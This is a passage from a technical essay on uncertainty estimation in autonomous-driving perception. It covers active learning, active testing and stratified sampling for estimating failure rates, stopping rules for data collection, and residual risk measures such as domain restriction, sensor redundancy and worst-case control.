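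Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues computed their epistemic scores from ten dropout passes, and dropout also did badly in Haussmann and colleagues' test. An ensemble might have done better. Calibration improved the scores, which suggests that poor estimates were part of the problem. Giving more weight to rare classes improved plain entropy by another 1 to 1.5 points. Detectors trained on 45% of the data were nearly as accurate as those trained on all of it.

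They ranked five selection methods on 100 different subsets of the same validation set. Some subsets gave the same ranking as the whole set, and others gave the reverse. They conclude that a difference of one point may not show which method is better, and this warning applies to every result here. Repeating such comparisons takes a long time, because running one method for six rounds on BDD100K took about 34 days on one graphics processor.

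Uncertainty can determine when a network that learns by driving receives a demonstration. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. Whenever the network's uncertainty was high compared with recent values, a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the traffic took over for a few steps, and the network trained on that driver's actions. In fairly dense traffic, the share of successful crossings rose from 67% to 74%, and in the densest traffic from 55% to 61%.

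Either kind of uncertainty could trigger the advice, and Abouelazm and colleagues did not test epistemic uncertainty alone. The gains are also not much larger than the variation between runs. Their more useful finding may be that the amount of advice matters. Allowing advice during up to half the training steps gave the best results, but allowing it during three quarters lowered success to 64% and 47%, worse than the network with no advice. Advice lasting a single step did not help either, perhaps because one step shows too little of a manoeuvre.

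### What the BALD score predicts

The simulations in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* suggest why mutual information, or the BALD score, works for choosing data, even if plain entropy often does as well. The score tracked how much information the next observation would provide about the model's parameters better than it tracked the eventual fall in predictive entropy.

Annotators always label canopied scooters as "pedestrian", and the learner that started with no information about this labeling shows the same pattern. All figures are in bits.

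| Scooters labelled so far | BALD score | Actual gain from the next label | Eventual fall in predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

Before any labels are added, the score exactly predicts the gain from the next label but is less than a third of the eventual fall in uncertainty. Later, it underestimates both because the learner still assigns some probability to a "vehicle" label, which would increase its uncertainty. The score is still much closer to the gain from the next label than to the eventual fall.

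In this example, the total entropy equals the long-run reduction in uncertainty, since unlimited data would remove all of the uncertainty. Entropy should therefore be the better rule for choosing data if the goal is long-run reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues examined active learning tasks in which entropy also estimated the long-run reduction better, but the BALD score still selected better data. They attribute this to the short rounds of active learning. They do not claim that this pattern always holds, and Feng and colleagues' classification results suggest the opposite.

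Bickford Smith and colleagues also identify a weakness in the score. It measures how much information a label would provide about the network's parameters, but some of that information may never affect a prediction the car has to make. For example, labelling an image from inside a multi-storey car park could give a motorway system a lot of information about car parks without improving its predictions on motorways. The researchers cite their earlier work showing that choosing data by the expected improvement in the predictions of interest can be more effective.

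### Random selection and real hazards

Random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds. It keeps the natural mix of scenes, needs no scoring, and avoids near-duplicates fairly well when the pool is large. In Haussmann and colleagues' test, it outperformed selection by mutual information estimated with dropout.

The reply is that a better rule can still beat random selection. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe one that does not use uncertainty. They tested it on an end-to-end driving network, using ten-second clips and a driving score that combines nine measures, including collisions, lane keeping and comfort. They report that it outperformed their baselines, which included random selection and choosing the clips with the highest entropy, with up to 80% less data. The method sorts the clips into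 groups, in this case by city, and uses small trial runs to estimate how the driving score improves as clips from each group are added. The estimated gain from n clips is

gain(n) = a(1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the most that the group can contribute and τ determines how quickly the benefit runs out. The method then repeatedly takes a clip from whichever group offers the largest next gain. Suppose clips from Pittsburgh have a = 2 and τ = 400, and clips from Las Vegas have a = 3 and τ = 2,000. The first Pittsburgh clip adds about 0.005 points and the first Las Vegas clip 0.0015. The method takes about 480 clips from Pittsburgh before the two are equal, and only then starts on Las Vegas.

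Choosing data by driving score also addresses the objection that novelty is not the same as hazard, because it ranks data by its effect on the driving. An inflatable dinosaur behind a garden fence may be new to every network in the ensemble but have no bearing on how the car should drive. An epistemic score would still rank it above a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, who is a familiar sight but could be killed. However, the trial runs needed for a driving score take computing time, and a score averaged over ordinary clips may give little weight to rare fatal situations.

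A less demanding approach is to let people define the hazard and use uncertainty only to rank the data within it. Haussmann and colleagues restricted the pool to night images and ranked them by disagreement about people and bicycles. Marvi and colleagues' self-play training goes further by creating difficult encounters with other road users instead of waiting for a fleet to record them.

Spending part of the labelling budget on random frames also makes sense, because selecting frames by uncertainty will never find a confident error. A thousand random frames have a 63% chance of including at least one example of something that appears in one frame in 1,000, but only a 1% chance for something that appears in one frame in 100,000. Labelling random frames can therefore reveal common blind spots, but finding rare ones requires another method, such as a second detector or a search through near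 misses. Random frames also help measure how often the network fails, which frames selected for their difficulty cannot do directly.

### When retraining breaks something

More data does not always make a network better at everything. Haussmann and colleagues ran three rounds of selection on their research dataset, adding 200,000 images each time. In one version the software could select only new images, while in the other it could also select images already in the training set, so difficult ones appeared several times. The scores can be compared with one another but not with those of the earlier tests.

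| Images in training | Random | Most uncertain new images | Most uncertain images, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

With new images only, accuracy fell in each round. The score for people dropped from 72.5 to 69.1 while the training set more than doubled. A likely reason is that the first round took the most difficult images, so later rounds had to add easier ones. Training on all 850,000 images gave 69.0 for people. Allowing repeats kept the share of difficult images high and required labels for only 402,000 different images, 57% of the number that random selection used in the last round. (The paper's text says 42%, which appears to be the saving.) Even with repeats, the score for cars was slightly lower than with random selection, 91.9 against 92.3.

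An average can also improve while individual cases get worse. Suppose the old network fails on 100 of 10,000 recorded test scenes, and retraining fixes 50 of those failures but causes 30 new ones in scenes the old network handled correctly. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, but if one of the new failures is not detecting a child at a crossing, the new version may be more dangerous. Developers therefore need to compare the two versions scene by scene, with extra attention to scenes where an error could injure somebody.

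After the night-time cycle, Haussmann and colleagues tested the new detectors on their old test set, where they performed about as well as the old detector. They took this as a sign that the old set did not cover all real conditions, since it did not show the large improvement at night. For the same reason, tests on the old set could miss a new weakness in conditions it doesn't cover.

The developer also has to set the uncertainty thresholds again, because the same score can mean something different after retraining. Recorded scenes and simulated drives are fairly easy to repeat for each version, but miles on public roads are harder to repeat, and those driven before the update are evidence about a network the cars no longer use.

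## Choosing tests and estimating a failure rate

Every retrained network needs new evidence that it is safe, but a developer can label only a small part of what a fleet records. An epistemic uncertainty score could help in three ways. It could help annotators find failures by selecting frames that the network has probably misread, show that the training data cover the operational design domain if the score is low throughout, and help estimate how often the system fails. These uses are easy to confuse because they rely on the same score and recordings, but a score that is good for finding failures can give a badly wrong failure rate.

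### Ten thousand frames

Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 frames of three kinds. The figures are invented.

| Kind of frame | Frames | Error rate | Errors | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | Low | Low |
| Familiar fog | 800 | 10% | 80 | Low | High |
| Unfamiliar objects | 200 | 20% | 40 | High | Low |

The network misreads 129 frames, so its true error rate is 1.29%. The developer doesn't know this and can afford only 200 labels.

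Annotators would find 40 errors if they labeled the 200 frames with the highest epistemic uncertainty, but only two or three if they labeled 200 random frames. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore excellent for finding failures, but a developer who took 20% as the network's failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of 15.

The annotators would also see no foggy scenes, even though fog causes 62% of the errors. The network has trained on plenty of fog, so its epistemic uncertainty there is low, but it still fails because fog hides objects.

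The bias can also make the estimate too low, in which case it no longer errs on the side of caution. Suppose retraining lowers the error rate on the unfamiliar objects to 0.1%. The same 200 frames would then probably show no errors, although the true rate would still be 0.89%.

### Weighting each group by its share

The remedy is to take labels from every group and weight each group's error rate by its share of the recordings:

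0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.29%.

The developer can still label more frames from one group than its share, because the weights correct for this. What remains is to divide the 200 labels so that the estimate varies as little as possible from one test to the next. If W is a group's share, p its error rate and n its number of labels, the standard error of the estimate is

√(Σ W² p(1 − p)/n),

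summed over the groups. It is smallest when each n is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)).

| How the developer divides 200 labels | Clear | Fog | Unfamiliar | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 180 | about 16 | about 4 | 0.80 |
| Equally | 67 | 67 | 67 | 0.47 |
| For the smallest standard error | 94 | 79 | 26 | 0.43 |
| Almost nothing for clear frames | 10 | 142 | 48 | 0.93 |

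The group sizes are rounded. The best division gives an estimate as precise as one from about 700 random labels. It assigns nearly half of the labels to clear frames, even though errors are rare there, because clear frames make up 90% of the recordings, so a small change in their error rate has a large effect on the total.

To choose the best division, the developer needs only a rough idea of the error rates, perhaps from the previous version of the network or a small pilot test, since equal groups do almost as well. Assuming that clear frames never fail is dangerous, because the developer might then test very few of them. With only ten clear frames, 99 out of 100 tests would have no errors in those frames and give an estimate of about 1.2%. In the remaining test, a single error would add 9 percentage points to the estimate.

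Epistemic uncertainty can help to form the groups, but grouping by it alone would put the foggy frames in with the clear ones, and the smallest possible standard error would be 0.71. Grouping by aleatoric uncertainty alone would reduce that to 0.64, because most of the errors in this example occur in fog.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) lists several earlier methods that divide the test data by the model's confidence and sample evenly within each group. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) clustered images by how well they expected the model to perform, then sampled from the clusters. On computer vision datasets, this gave consistently more precise estimates than random sampling, with efficiency gains of up to ten times.

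### Active testing

Active testing takes the idea further by giving every frame its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, describe the following procedure:

1. Train a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate the possible true answers for each unlabelled frame.
2. Use those answers to calculate the expected loss of the network under test.
3. Draw a frame at random, with a probability proportional to its expected loss, and have an annotator label it.
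4. Calculate the actual loss and multiply it by a weight that corrects for the frame's chance of selection.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if there is time, and draw again.
6. Average the weighted losses.

If the pool has N frames, the developer will label M of them, and the m-th draw picks its frame with probability q, the weight is

v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

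When M is much smaller than N, this is roughly 1/(Nq). A frame twice as likely to be drawn as under random sampling therefore counts half as much. Averaged over many repetitions of the test, the estimate equals the loss on the whole pool, even if the surrogate is poor.

That holds only if every frame has some chance of selection, so Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability. A fleet that uploads only uncertain frames doesn't meet this condition, and weighting can't account for the frames it never uploads. But if the cars also upload a random one in 1,000 of the other frames, each of those can count as 1,000 frames in the estimate.

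Both kinds of uncertainty contribute to the expected loss. For a numerical answer with squared error,

expected loss = (network's prediction − surrogate's mean)² + surrogate's variance,

and the surrogate's variance is the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose the network places a trailer at 40 metres and an ensemble used as the surrogate places it at 44, with an aleatoric variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 7. The expected loss is 16 + 9 + 7 = 32. Leaving out the aleatoric part would make the frame less likely to be tested, although an error due to noise raises the average loss as much as any other error.

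If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, drawing frames in proportion to expected loss can be a poor choice. In the 10,000-frame example, it would give about 14 labels to clear frames, 124 to fog and 62 to unfamiliar objects, and the standard error would be 0.80, no better than with random sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the root mean square of the possible losses, which here is the square root of the error probability. An error is 100 times as likely on a fog frame as on a clear one, but this rule makes the fog frame only ten times as likely to be drawn. Clear frames then get about 91 labels, fog 81 and unfamiliar objects 29, and the standard error is 0.43.

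### How many test labels it saves

Kossen and colleagues tested their method on standard collections of small images. It needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to estimate the loss equally precisely on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, it needed about half as many. They found a similar saving when they estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the minimum chance of selection raised the share of images that looked easy.

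Kossen and colleagues also tested mutual information, the usual epistemic score, for choosing test images. It did worse than the entropy of the network's own predictions. They explain that ignoring noise helps in choosing training data but not in evaluation, "where all uncertainty is relevant". The comparison covers only one type of network on pictures of clothing, but the result agrees with the theory and is direct evidence against using the epistemic score alone to choose tests.

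The network's entropy wasn't reliable either. When Kossen and colleagues trained an ordinary network on only 250 clothing images, sampling by its entropy was worse than sampling at random. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a much simpler model that averages many decision trees. It helped because it made different mistakes from the network. On the larger CIFAR-100 test, the network's entropy underestimated the loss on some confident errors by orders of magnitude, while an ensemble detected most of them.

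*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) gives epistemic uncertainty a larger role. It uses the surrogate to predict the loss on every unlabelled example, instead of reweighting the labelled ones. To improve the surrogate, it chooses examples to label where the surrogate's epistemic uncertainty is high and the label would affect the estimate. But any error in the surrogate directly affects the estimated failure rate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that the method could be very accurate with few labels, but they point out that its estimates are biased.

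They also found that random sampling did better than Kossen and colleagues' method on CIFAR-100 and on a small version of ImageNet. They suggest that the surrogate had predicted the losses poorly, and their networks and surrogates were different from those in the 2021 tests. So a developer can't count on the method to do better than random sampling without testing the surrogate.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' own method adds a second predictor, which labels every example in the pool cheaply and imperfectly. For a car company this could be a large model that is too slow to run in a vehicle. Let ℓ be the true loss on a frame, ℓ′ the loss calculated from the cheap label, and R′ the average of ℓ′ over the whole pool. The method replaces each ℓ with

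ℓ − λ(ℓ′ − R′),

and then samples and reweights as before. The term in brackets averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the correction adds no bias, however bad the cheap labels are. With the best λ, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the standard error by 40%, but a correlation of 0.3 would cut it by only 5%. With 500 labels per test and 1,000 repetitions, the method beat random sampling on CIFAR-100 for every λ they tried. On the small ImageNet it did so for all but one.

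The method also produces confidence intervals, which are more useful in a safety case than a single number. However, the intervals become accurate only as the number of labels grows, which is a serious limit when errors are rare. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1% and a developer labels 200 random frames. In 82% of such tests there would be no errors, and the usual interval based on a bell curve would then have a width of zero. An exact calculation would rule out only error rates above about 1.5%.

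### Street scenes and simulated drives

In *MetaAT*, Su, Li and colleagues at the University of Connecticut and Bosch applied active testing to street scenes. They trained a second network to predict the size of the tested network's errors in each region of an image. This second network receives the image, the tested network's class probabilities and their entropy. Annotators label only the regions selected using its predictions, and the estimate uses the same weights as that of Kossen and colleagues.

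The table shows how far the estimates were from the true loss on Cityscapes, as a percentage of that loss. Each figure is an average over four tested networks and a range of labelling budgets.

| Method | Whole images (up to 5% labelled) | Regions of 32 × 32 pixels (up to 0.2%) | Regions of 16 × 16 pixels (up to 0.08%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11.5% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| Kossen and colleagues' method | 15.2% | 18.7% | 15.1% |
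| *Active Surrogate Estimators* | 10.0% | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| MetaAT | 5.7% | 9.1% | 7.9% |

Su and colleagues highlight an error of 1.36% with only 0.07% of the annotations, but this comes from one favourable annotation budget. The averages are a better guide, and they are still good. The older methods, which both rely on ensembles, did little or no better than random sampling, and Su and colleagues suggest that the ensembles lacked diversity. In one picture of food, the method that uses epistemic uncertainty predicted larger errors on the plate than on the overlapping food, where the errors actually were. They attribute this to the unusual background.

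These results concern the average loss over pixels, which is quite different from a car's failure rate. McAllister and colleagues argue that missed and falsely detected objects matter more than precise outlines. A network could label nearly every pixel in a street scene correctly and still miss a child who occupies only 200 pixels.

Researchers have applied the same principle to whole drives in simulators. They simulate dangerous conditions more often than these occur in reality, then weight each drive to correct for this. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that its method had a bias below 10% and at most half the variance of the comparison methods. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) combines tests selected using a surrogate with ordinary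 draws from the input distribution, so that the tests eventually cover the whole domain and do not depend entirely on the surrogate. Both methods depend on knowing how often each condition really occurs. If pedestrians step into the road five times as often as the simulator assumes, the estimated rate of collisions with them will be about one-fifth of the true rate.

### Low uncertainty as evidence of coverage

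A developer might also use epistemic uncertainty to show that the training data cover the domain. A high uncertainty score is fairly good evidence of a gap, but a low score is weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose a network has not learned 2% of the situations in its domain, and its score is high for 70% of those and for 5% of the rest. A high score then raises the chance that a situation is unlearned from 2% to 22%, while a low score lowers it to 0.6%. About six of every 1,000 situations with low scores would therefore still be unlearned.

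Scoring more frames of the same situation doesn't help much, because networks that make the same mistake on one frame will probably agree on the next one too.

The developer can estimate the 70% by experiment, for example by leaving every tram out of a training set and checking whether the score rises when trams appear. Repeating this with other objects would show how often the score detects a known gap. It can't show how well the score detects objects that nobody thought to leave out, which are the ones the developer most needs to find.

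The score also covers only what the cars have recorded. An object that appears in none of 10,000 independently chosen frames could still appear in up to one in 3,300 frames on the road. Consecutive frames from the same drive are far from independent, so in practice the object could be even more common.

### Why the failure rate needs outside labels

When labels are expensive, the failure rate can be estimated from the network's own probabilities, but the estimate is reliable only if those probabilities are well calibrated. If the network gives its chosen answers an average probability of 98.71%, the estimated failure rate is 1.29%.

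Bickford Smith and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, under certain assumptions, a model's predictive uncertainty is the best estimate of its own future loss according to the model's beliefs. Nothing guarantees that those beliefs are accurate, so the estimate may be inaccurate too.

Suppose a network assigns 99.9% to "sky" for a white patch. The software calculates every uncertainty score from the image and the weights, so the scores are the same whether the patch is sky or the side of a trailer. On 1,000 such patches, the network could make anywhere from no errors to 1,000, depending on how many are trailers. Only information from outside the network can distinguish the two cases. An ensemble has the same problem, because its scores come from the same image and more weights.

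Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore separate a model's uncertainty from its performance and from the spread of the true answers. With logarithmic loss, the expected loss is the spread plus the penalty for using the wrong probabilities. Take the shapes in fog that are pedestrians half the time and posts half the time, so that the spread is 1 bit:

| Probability of "pedestrian" | Model's own uncertainty | Expected loss | Penalty |
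|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 1.74 bits | 0.74 bits |

The second model has less than half the uncertainty of the first but performs much worse, so a developer who compared them by uncertainty would choose the wrong one.

The outside information can come from a human expert, a physical sensor or another program, and Bickford Smith and colleagues note that it can be imperfect too. Suppose a network misclassifies 0.1% of frames and the annotators mislabel 0.5%. With two classes, the network would appear to be wrong on about 0.6% of frames, and most of those apparent errors would be annotation mistakes. Estimating very low error rates therefore requires very accurate labels, perhaps with several people checking each disagreement.

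Even McAllister and colleagues, who want every part of a driving system to estimate its uncertainty, would check those estimates against known outcomes. They would judge the whole vehicle by measures such as crashes, comfort and journey efficiency, and they ask whether improving one component improves these results. An error rate of 1.29% per frame is not a crash rate, because missing a cyclist in one frame out of 30 may do no harm, while missing the same cyclist in all 30 may be fatal. A failure that occurs once in 100 million miles is also very unlikely to be in the 10,000 frames at all, whichever of them the developer labels.

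### When to stop collecting data

Even so, one could use epistemic uncertainty to decide when to stop collecting data. If each new batch of recordings lowers the uncertainty score by less than the one before, further batches may not be worth collecting. This rule depends only on the trend, so it matters less that a given score has no fixed meaning.

I think this is partly right, for data from a single source. In the 10,000-frame example, the low epistemic score in fog correctly suggests that more foggy images would not help much. The money would be better spent on another sensor or on the unfamiliar objects.

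But a score that has stopped falling may only mean that more data from the same source won't lower it further. A company that had recorded only on motorways would also have to score frames from town centres before it stopped collecting data altogether.

The score can also be low when a learner still has a lot to learn, as it was for the one that had only ten labelled scooters in its training data. A stopping rule based on the score is therefore likely to be least reliable for rare objects.

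Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend choosing data by estimating how much a limited batch would reduce uncertainty. This estimate would make a better stopping rule, because the developer could compare it with the cost of the batch. However, it uses the current model to simulate the new data, and is likely to be less accurate for larger batches. It may be accurate enough for deciding whether to label the next 1,000 frames, but not for forecasting how much the next million would reduce uncertainty.

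The end of useful data collection also doesn't mean that the system is safe. In the example, once retraining has dealt with the unfamiliar objects, the epistemic score is low for all 10,000 frames, so under the rule data collection stops. The error rate is still 0.89%, and nearly all the errors occur in fog. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of the errors and on the acceptance criteria, and the score doesn't account for either.

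A safer rule is to stop when the error rate on labelled frames no longer improves enough to justify the cost, though measuring small improvements takes many labels. To show at the usual 95% level that a drop in the error rate from 1.29% to 1.00% was not due to chance, a developer would need about 10,000 random frames for each version of the network. Testing both versions on the same frames would reduce this to about 1,300 if retraining caused no new errors, and to about 4,000 if, in every 10,000 frames, it fixed 59 errors and caused 30 new ones.

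If a developer repeatedly tests on the same frames and uses the results to decide when to stop, those frames become a validation set in the machine-learning sense, and the chosen version may look good on them partly by luck. The failure rate in the safety case should come from a fresh sample not used in that decision.

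## What to do about the uncertainty that data cannot remove

In the example of 10,000 frames, retraining on the unfamiliar objects left about 89 errors, 80 of them in fog. Since training on more images of fog would remove few of those 80, the developer has to reduce them some other way or show that the remaining danger is acceptable.

### Residual risk and the safety case

Safety engineers often define risk as expected harm, which depends on how often a situation occurs, how likely the system is to fail in it and how bad the result is. Suppose a car meets 40 pedestrians crossing in low-sun glare in a million kilometres and reacts too late to 1% of them. It also meets one pedestrian in a bulky costume, with a 20% chance of reacting too late. The expected number of collisions is 0.4 from glare and 0.2 from costumes. An assessment that counted only epistemic uncertainty would omit the glare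 collisions, which are two thirds of the risk.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all safety measures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the residual risk is acceptable for a stated use. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, the chipmaker's technical brief by Topan, Anand and colleagues, calls the safety case a living document because the argument has to hold throughout the product's life, not just at launch.

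### One estimate for both kinds

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by engineers at BMW and outside specialists, sets out how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. BMW used the framework to develop and release its first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road. In the paper's examples, a pedestrian unexpectedly stepping into the lane and a brake failure are both aleatoric. Uncertainty about the exact wheel diameter, which the car needs to measure its speed, is epistemic and shrinks as the car drives.

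A further example has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 recorded encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian is aleatoric, while uncertainty about its long-run miss rate is epistemic. If every miss rate was equally plausible before the test, k misses in n encounters give a probability of missing the next pedestrian of

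p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so even the sensor with a perfect record has some chance of failing. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 91,000. A developer who tested only the finished car would need roughly 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

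The distinction is "not crucial" for the paper because estimates like this combine both kinds of uncertainty, but it still helps the developer decide what to do next. If the first sensor went 10,000 encounters without a miss, its estimate would fall to about 1 in 10,000. If the third sensor really misses 0.2% of pedestrians, its estimate would settle at 0.2% however long the company kept recording, and only a better sensor would lower it.

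The saving in data depends on the sensors failing independently. If one encounter in 10,000 happens in rain so heavy that both the camera and the lidar miss the pedestrian, the car is about ten times as likely to fail. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such rain. The BMW engineers assume independence only for a first analysis, and their validation process has a separate step for dependent failures.

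### Four ways to deal with uncertainty

In 2020 Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, adapted an established scheme for dealing with faults in computer systems. The two researchers, from the car-parts maker Bosch, divide the available measures into four groups:

| Approach | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoids the source of uncertainty | Restrict the operational design domain; use simple designs and well-understood parts |
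| Removal | Learns more, before or after release | Run designed experiments; observe cars in use and update them |
| Tolerance | Builds a system that can cope | Overlap the sensors' fields of view; use networks that estimate their uncertainty |
| Forecasting | Estimates how much uncertainty remains | Use the estimate when deciding whether to release |

Gansch and Adee recommend trying prevention first, because it makes further measures unnecessary. Collecting training data is a form of removal, so a company that relies only on retraining neglects the other three approaches.

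### Restricting where the car drives

BMW's system shows how many situations a manufacturer can rule out in advance. It works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, so it should rarely encounter cyclists or oncoming cars turning across its path.

In the 10,000-frame example, excluding fog would lower the error rate from 0.89% to 0.10% without any change to the network, but the car would need to recognise fog reliably. If it missed 5% of the foggy frames, those 40 frames would add about four errors and raise the error rate to 0.14%. The restriction also has to work in practice. Near Williston, the software did not prevent use on a road that the manual excluded.

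If the system is restricted from driving in fog, a person may have to drive instead, and people also have trouble seeing in fog. The restriction lowers the system's residual risk, but it lowers the total risk on the road only if the human driver is safer than the system would have been.

### Better sensors, lower speeds and larger gaps

In the earlier example of a trailer in fog, adding a radar removed over 95% of the aleatoric variance. But an extra sensor helps much less if it fails in the same conditions as the first. Two cameras facing a low sun may both lose the same pedestrian in glare, whereas a radar doesn't depend on visible light.

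Driving more slowly makes a late detection of a pedestrian less dangerous, although it doesn't make the pedestrian visible sooner. Suppose glare hides a pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | Stops with 5.9 m to spare |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | Stops with 0.6 m to spare |
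| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | Hits the pedestrian at 49 km/h |

A larger gap to the car ahead also gives the system more time. If noisy measurements make it take half a second longer to detect that the car ahead is braking, it needs 14 more metres at 100 kilometres per hour.

When no reasonable speed is safe, the last resort is a minimal-risk stop, in which the car stops in the safest place it can reach. On a quiet street this may be the kerb. On a foggy motorway, stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash, because drivers behind may not see the car in time. The car may also have to find the hard shoulder using the sensors whose poor performance made it stop, so the developer needs to plan for this manoeuvre before the sensors deteriorate.

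Some safeguards need no perception. The BMW engineers describe a lane-keeping system that could injure people by steering too sharply. A fixed limit on the steering force prevents this without having to recognise the lane. The car may still drift, but an attentive driver can usually correct a gentle drift. One lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours might therefore be acceptable, and road tests can verify a rate that high. At Level 3 and above, the driver is much less of a backup, so the automated system must be far more reliable.

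### Acting on the most dangerous possibility

A car that always drove as if in fog would be unbearably slow, so some researchers adjust its behaviour to its current uncertainty. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested one method on a simulated car that followed another car using camera images:

1. In 20 kinds of weather, they recorded about 5,000 pairs of measurements, each containing what the perception software reported and the true situation.
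2. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights, to turn each report into a set of possible true situations.
3. While driving, the software picked the riskiest situation in the set and controlled the car as if it were true.

For instance, if the perception system estimated that the car ahead was 30 metres away, but the set of possible distances ranged from 22 to 35 metres, the software would, other things being equal, use a distance close to 22 metres.

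Miao and colleagues ran 54 drives, combining three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers. With perfect perception, every drive was safe. With the ordinary perception software, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 drives, all in the five settings with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 drives safe, and those 33 took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

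In the 12 drives that remained unsafe, the set at some point left out the true situation. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the set always includes the true situation, the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and their measure ranks the risks correctly. On new data, the set included the true situation only 91.2% of the time. The controller may also matter, since nine of the 12 unsafe drives used the same one, while another was safe in every corrected drive.

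The method computes its range by sampling network weights, a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, even though the failures occurred in fog and rain. A safe speed depends on how close the vehicle ahead might be, whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

### An agent that knows when its perception is wrong

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested whether an agent could learn a suitable response for itself through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The agent had to follow a periodically braking car along 150 metres of straight road in the CARLA simulator, as quickly as possible and without colliding. It could accelerate and brake but not steer.

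The agent received a coarse overhead map of 100 pixels. To imitate poor perception, Grabowsky and colleagues deleted other vehicles from it for periods of 50 to 400 time steps. They trained one agent with a correct map, a second with the faulty map, and a third with the faulty map plus a code identifying the missing vehicles. The table gives the results of 60 test runs per agent, in which the errors changed during the drive.

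| Agent | Runs finished | Share of actions that were braking | Average gap to the car ahead | Average distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct maps | 0% | 22% | 23 m | 53 m |
| Trained on faulty maps, not informed | 58% | 70% | 38 m | 133 m |
| Trained on faulty maps, informed | 33% | 57% | 29 m | 116 m |

The informed agent did adapt. In one run, it followed at 10 to 15 metres when it knew that only the car behind was missing from the map, and slowly dropped back when a car ahead was missing. Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise this, and also that the informed agent generally drove faster than the uninformed one.

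But the informed agent finished less often than the uninformed agent in all five test conditions. With a correct map, it finished 60% of its runs and the uninformed agent finished 70%. A run failed if the agent collided, barely moved in the first 500 time steps or took more than 7,500 steps. In the mixed test, the informed agent's runs lasted 2,516 steps on average, so at most about a third can have reached the time limit. At least another third must have ended in a collision or a failure to start. The experiment shows that giving an agent information about uncertainty changes how it drives, but not that it makes the driving safer.

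The agent's information was also unrealistically good. An agent that receives a code meaning that the nearest car ahead is missing from the map can infer that there is a car ahead. A real uncertainty estimate would at best indicate that something might be missing, and it could be wrong. The short, straight road and the lack of steering further limit the result.

### What the model of the world leaves out

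Gansch and Adee add ontological uncertainty to the usual two kinds. It is complete ignorance of something relevant that the model of the world omits. They illustrate it with an imaginary universe that astronomers believe contains only two planets. The astronomers have epistemic uncertainty because they know only imprecisely how the planets' mass is distributed. Their ignorance of a third planet is ontological uncertainty, and they discover that planet only when the other two move in a way that the model cannot explain.

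Their driving example is a camera system that recognises only cars and pedestrians. The engineers expect 60% of objects to be cars and 30% to be pedestrians, and reserve 10% for anything else. The proportions describe aleatoric uncertainty about which object comes next, while the last category represents ontological uncertainty. For a real car, their analysis gives these probabilities:

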